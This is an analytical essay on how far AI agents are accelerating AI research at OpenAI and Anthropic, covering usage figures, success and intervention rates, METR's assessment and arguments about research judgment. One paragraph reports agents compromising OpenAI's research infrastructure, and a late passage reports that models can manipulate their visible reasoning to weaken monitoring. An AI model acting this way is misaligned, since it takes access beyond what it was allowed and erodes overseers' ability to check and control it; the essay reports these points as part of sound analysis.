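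As Gear Live (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The definition also doesn't specify what share of such tasks the system must complete or how much direction it may receive, so an agent that finished one three-day task in five, with a person correcting it twice a day, would arguably qualify. The data OpenAI published with the announcement are more informative than the label.

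### Agent-hours, tokens and interventions

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the people's working time. A researcher can reach 3.1 agent-workdays in a day by running three agents for a little over eight hours each.

OpenAI measured time, not output, although Kahn reads the figure as more than three days of research output per human day. An agent that spends the night repeating a failed fix adds as much to the total as one that spends it solving the problem. The figure could also understate the agents' contribution, since they often work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A minority of researchers probably accounts for most of the agent-hours, since the median researcher used more than $600 of model calls a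 day at public prices, while one in ten used more than $7,000.

The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown, so agents can't account for all of the increase. The evidence is clearer that agents have taken over troubleshooting. Attendance dropped at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, those questions did not move to another channel run by people.

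To find out what the agents were working on, OpenAI sorted their output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases:

| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models |
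| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, other groups' work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August all categories had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the tokens the agents wrote.

This suggests that people still make most of the choices in the first phase, but the share of tokens is a poor measure of who decides, because decisions take few tokens. In Hu and colleagues' tests on ProgramBench, an average run produced about 47,000 tokens. A 500-token plan at the start would be about 1 percent of that, even if it determined everything that followed. An agent that made every decision itself could therefore also show a minimal share of planning. OpenAI says plainly that people set the priorities, judge which ideas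 and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, which is better evidence than the token share.

On July 20, people at OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. They paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment. In August they restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to work on other models.

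The tasks that agents completed also involved a lot of human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Let s be the share of tasks that succeed when people can step in, and i the share of those successes in which somebody did. Then

success without intervention = s · (1 − i)

People intervened in more than half of the successful tasks, so if 80 percent of all tasks succeeded, agents completed fewer than 40 percent without help. Agents might have managed some of the others alone, because a person may step in just to save time or to change a preference. But OpenAI used an agent to classify the outcomes and left out sessions with an uncertain result. Those probably include many of the open-ended sessions, where agents tend to need more help.

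METR's time horizon of about a working week for the best models doesn't contradict these figures. The models fail about half the time on tasks of that length, and OpenAI's data include models from early 2026.

### Anthropic's open-ended sessions and speed test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's employees gain responsibility. They start by carrying out tasks that someone else has specified, then design their own approach to a given goal, and at the most senior level decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic reports that Claude can now often do the first two kinds of work but is still much weaker at the third. One employee said people's advantage was in "seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the confines of the immediate task."

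Evidence for the second kind comes from coding sessions inside the company. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent had clearly done the job without needing corrections. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's, which allows interventions.

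One such session began after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

Claude had to find a method, but the goal was clear because everyone could see whether the jobs still crashed. The 76 percent success rate is therefore mainly evidence that Claude can find its own way to a result people will recognise. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues were harder in this respect, because the agents had to work out what would count as a good answer. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, and Anthropic notes that changes in the workload can move the success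 rate in the short term.

In a second test, scored by how much faster the code runs, Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

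Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how wasteful the starting code is. Removing unnecessary work that takes up 98 percent of a program's running time would make it 50 times faster, but a program that engineers had already tuned would offer no such gain. The comparison between models is still sound, and it shows that they have become much better at experiments with a set goal.

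### 129 detours

Anthropic also tried to measure judgment itself. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. The test worked as follows:

1. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.
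2. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person's step or the model's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. With 129 moments, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 129), or about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

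The 64 percent does not mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic chose moments at which the person had gone wrong, and even an ordinary alternative may look good next to a step that is known to have failed. The judge also knew the result of the person's step but had to guess the result of the model's step, because nobody carried it out.

To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 other moments when the person's next step had been strong. The judge picked the model's step in only about 20 percent of them. So it doesn't simply pick whatever another Claude model writes, although it may still be somewhat biased towards it.

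The two results together allow a rough estimate of how the model would compare over a whole session. If a share q of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model's suggestion wins

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time. With one detour in five decisions, that is 29 percent. The model would break even only if about 68 percent of the person's decisions were detours. Many real decisions fall somewhere between the two groups, so the exact figure means little, but a model that replaced the researcher at every step would probably have done worse.

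Anthropic acknowledges that the test is not a like-for-like comparison and uses it to track improvement from one model to the next. The test is reasonable evidence of that improvement, but it covers only single steps. The agent in the TabPFN shadow evaluation took many sensible steps, such as catching its own statistical error, in a project it should have abandoned.

### From more code to faster progress

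Faster work on individual tasks does not necessarily mean faster research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's staff gave a lower figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean the company is indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. The post calls that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) expressed similar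 doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing, and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate productivity from the amount of code instead, and concluded that 8 times as much code implies that researchers at Anthropic get more than twice as much done. Part of the reasoning is that if coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise would mean that the other work limits output less than this, or that much of the new code is worth little. Kwa makes the strong assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

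METR later estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

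Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

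AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's narrower claim concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks. A model could improve twice as fast on these tasks while hardly getting better at choosing research questions.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors speed up. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but it notes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The public has to take part of METR's judgment on trust, but an outside team that took no payment is still a better source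 than a company assessing itself.

There is some reason to be wary of the companies' own summaries. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic had at least acknowledged that it was becoming less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

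The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In a stock market filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

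### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI doubles the overall pace of research, it must speed up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

First, a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them c and a. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, then for the total to double, a has to rise by a factor of

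k = (2(c + a) − c) / a = 2 + c / a

If compute and algorithms contributed equally, k is 3. If compute contributed half as much, k is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with √(labour × experiment compute). Making discovery 2 to 3 times faster with the same compute would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

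Third, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a faster pace uses them up sooner. Keeping up that pace therefore takes more and more labour. Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps 10 times, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

The 10 is very uncertain, as Cotra stresses, and small changes in the assumptions move it a lot. If c and a were equal but overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast (METR's lower estimate), k would be 1.8 and the labour factor in the second step would be about 3 instead of 9. The agreement with the staff's estimates is weak support because such estimates are so unreliable. But if both computing power and labour limit research, doubling progress still requires considerably more than doubling the work researchers get done.

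### Is judgment the limit?

Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most, and that without this ability Claude is only a capable assistant. Its first answer is that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Inventions like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents do this well. A laboratory's rate of progress would then depend mostly on how many experiments it can run and how soon it gets the results.

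The second answer is that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while agents do the rest. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so each researcher would steer far more projects than before.

Finally, taste may be a skill that models can learn like any other. Models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and later learned to do both. Anthropic sees the rise from 51 to 64 percent on the test with the 129 detours as an early sign that judgment is improving in the same way.

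Those who think judgment is the limit can accept much of this and still reply that faster execution makes it more important to choose well. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. If a laboratory has enough computing power for ten large experiments a quarter and 2 percent of ideas are good, picking at random will find an average of 0.2 good ideas a quarter, whether agents supply 100 candidates or 1,000. The extra candidates help only if someone picks better. A commenter on Kwa's post described something like this in product development, where a team now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

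Small experiments can help with some of the choices about which projects to pursue, and agents run these experiments very well. But the results have to predict what happens at full scale, and the one weak-to-strong method that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model made no clear difference there. Knowing when to quit also matters, because every failing project that continues takes computing power from a better one. The agents in the shadow evaluations stuck with failing projects for days.

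The comparison with jokes is not very reassuring either. Anyone can immediately tell whether an explanation of a joke is right, so developers can collect as many judgments as they need to train a model. Research programmes take much longer to judge, so they provide far fewer training examples. The detour test suggests a partial way around this, since developers can often tell from a session log within hours whether a step was a mistake. They could use those judgments to train a model to choose better next steps, but this would help less with choosing the programme.

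METR's assessment is evidence against the strictest version of the critics' view, which is that human judgment is already a hard limit. If it were, AI could hardly have been the main reason progress doubled. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

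Kapoor and Narayanan used Amdahl's law to argue against explosive progress, and it also gives a rough estimate of how much further output could rise. If people still do a share h of the original work at their old speed, total output can rise to at most 1/h times its original level. A tenfold increase is possible only if h is 10 percent or less, which fits Anthropic's single-digit figure. At 5 percent, the limit would be 20 times. The need for human judgment could therefore limit output, even if the companies have not reached that limit yet.

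People may also still be needed to keep the agents under control. In an essay published alongside the intern announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check on its behaviour. Advanced models can manipulate that reasoning, and they can complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Better research taste would not remove this limit, and an agent that needed less direction would give people fewer chances to notice problems.

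People can be indispensable even if they do only a small share of the work. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines stages of automation by what would happen if the people left. At the first stage, adequacy, machines could just barely make progress alone. Full automation of AI research would mean that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. A company whose researchers get ten times as much done might still nearly stop if they left, if they do the one part of the work that agents can't. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an estimate of how much its research would slow down without its technical staff.
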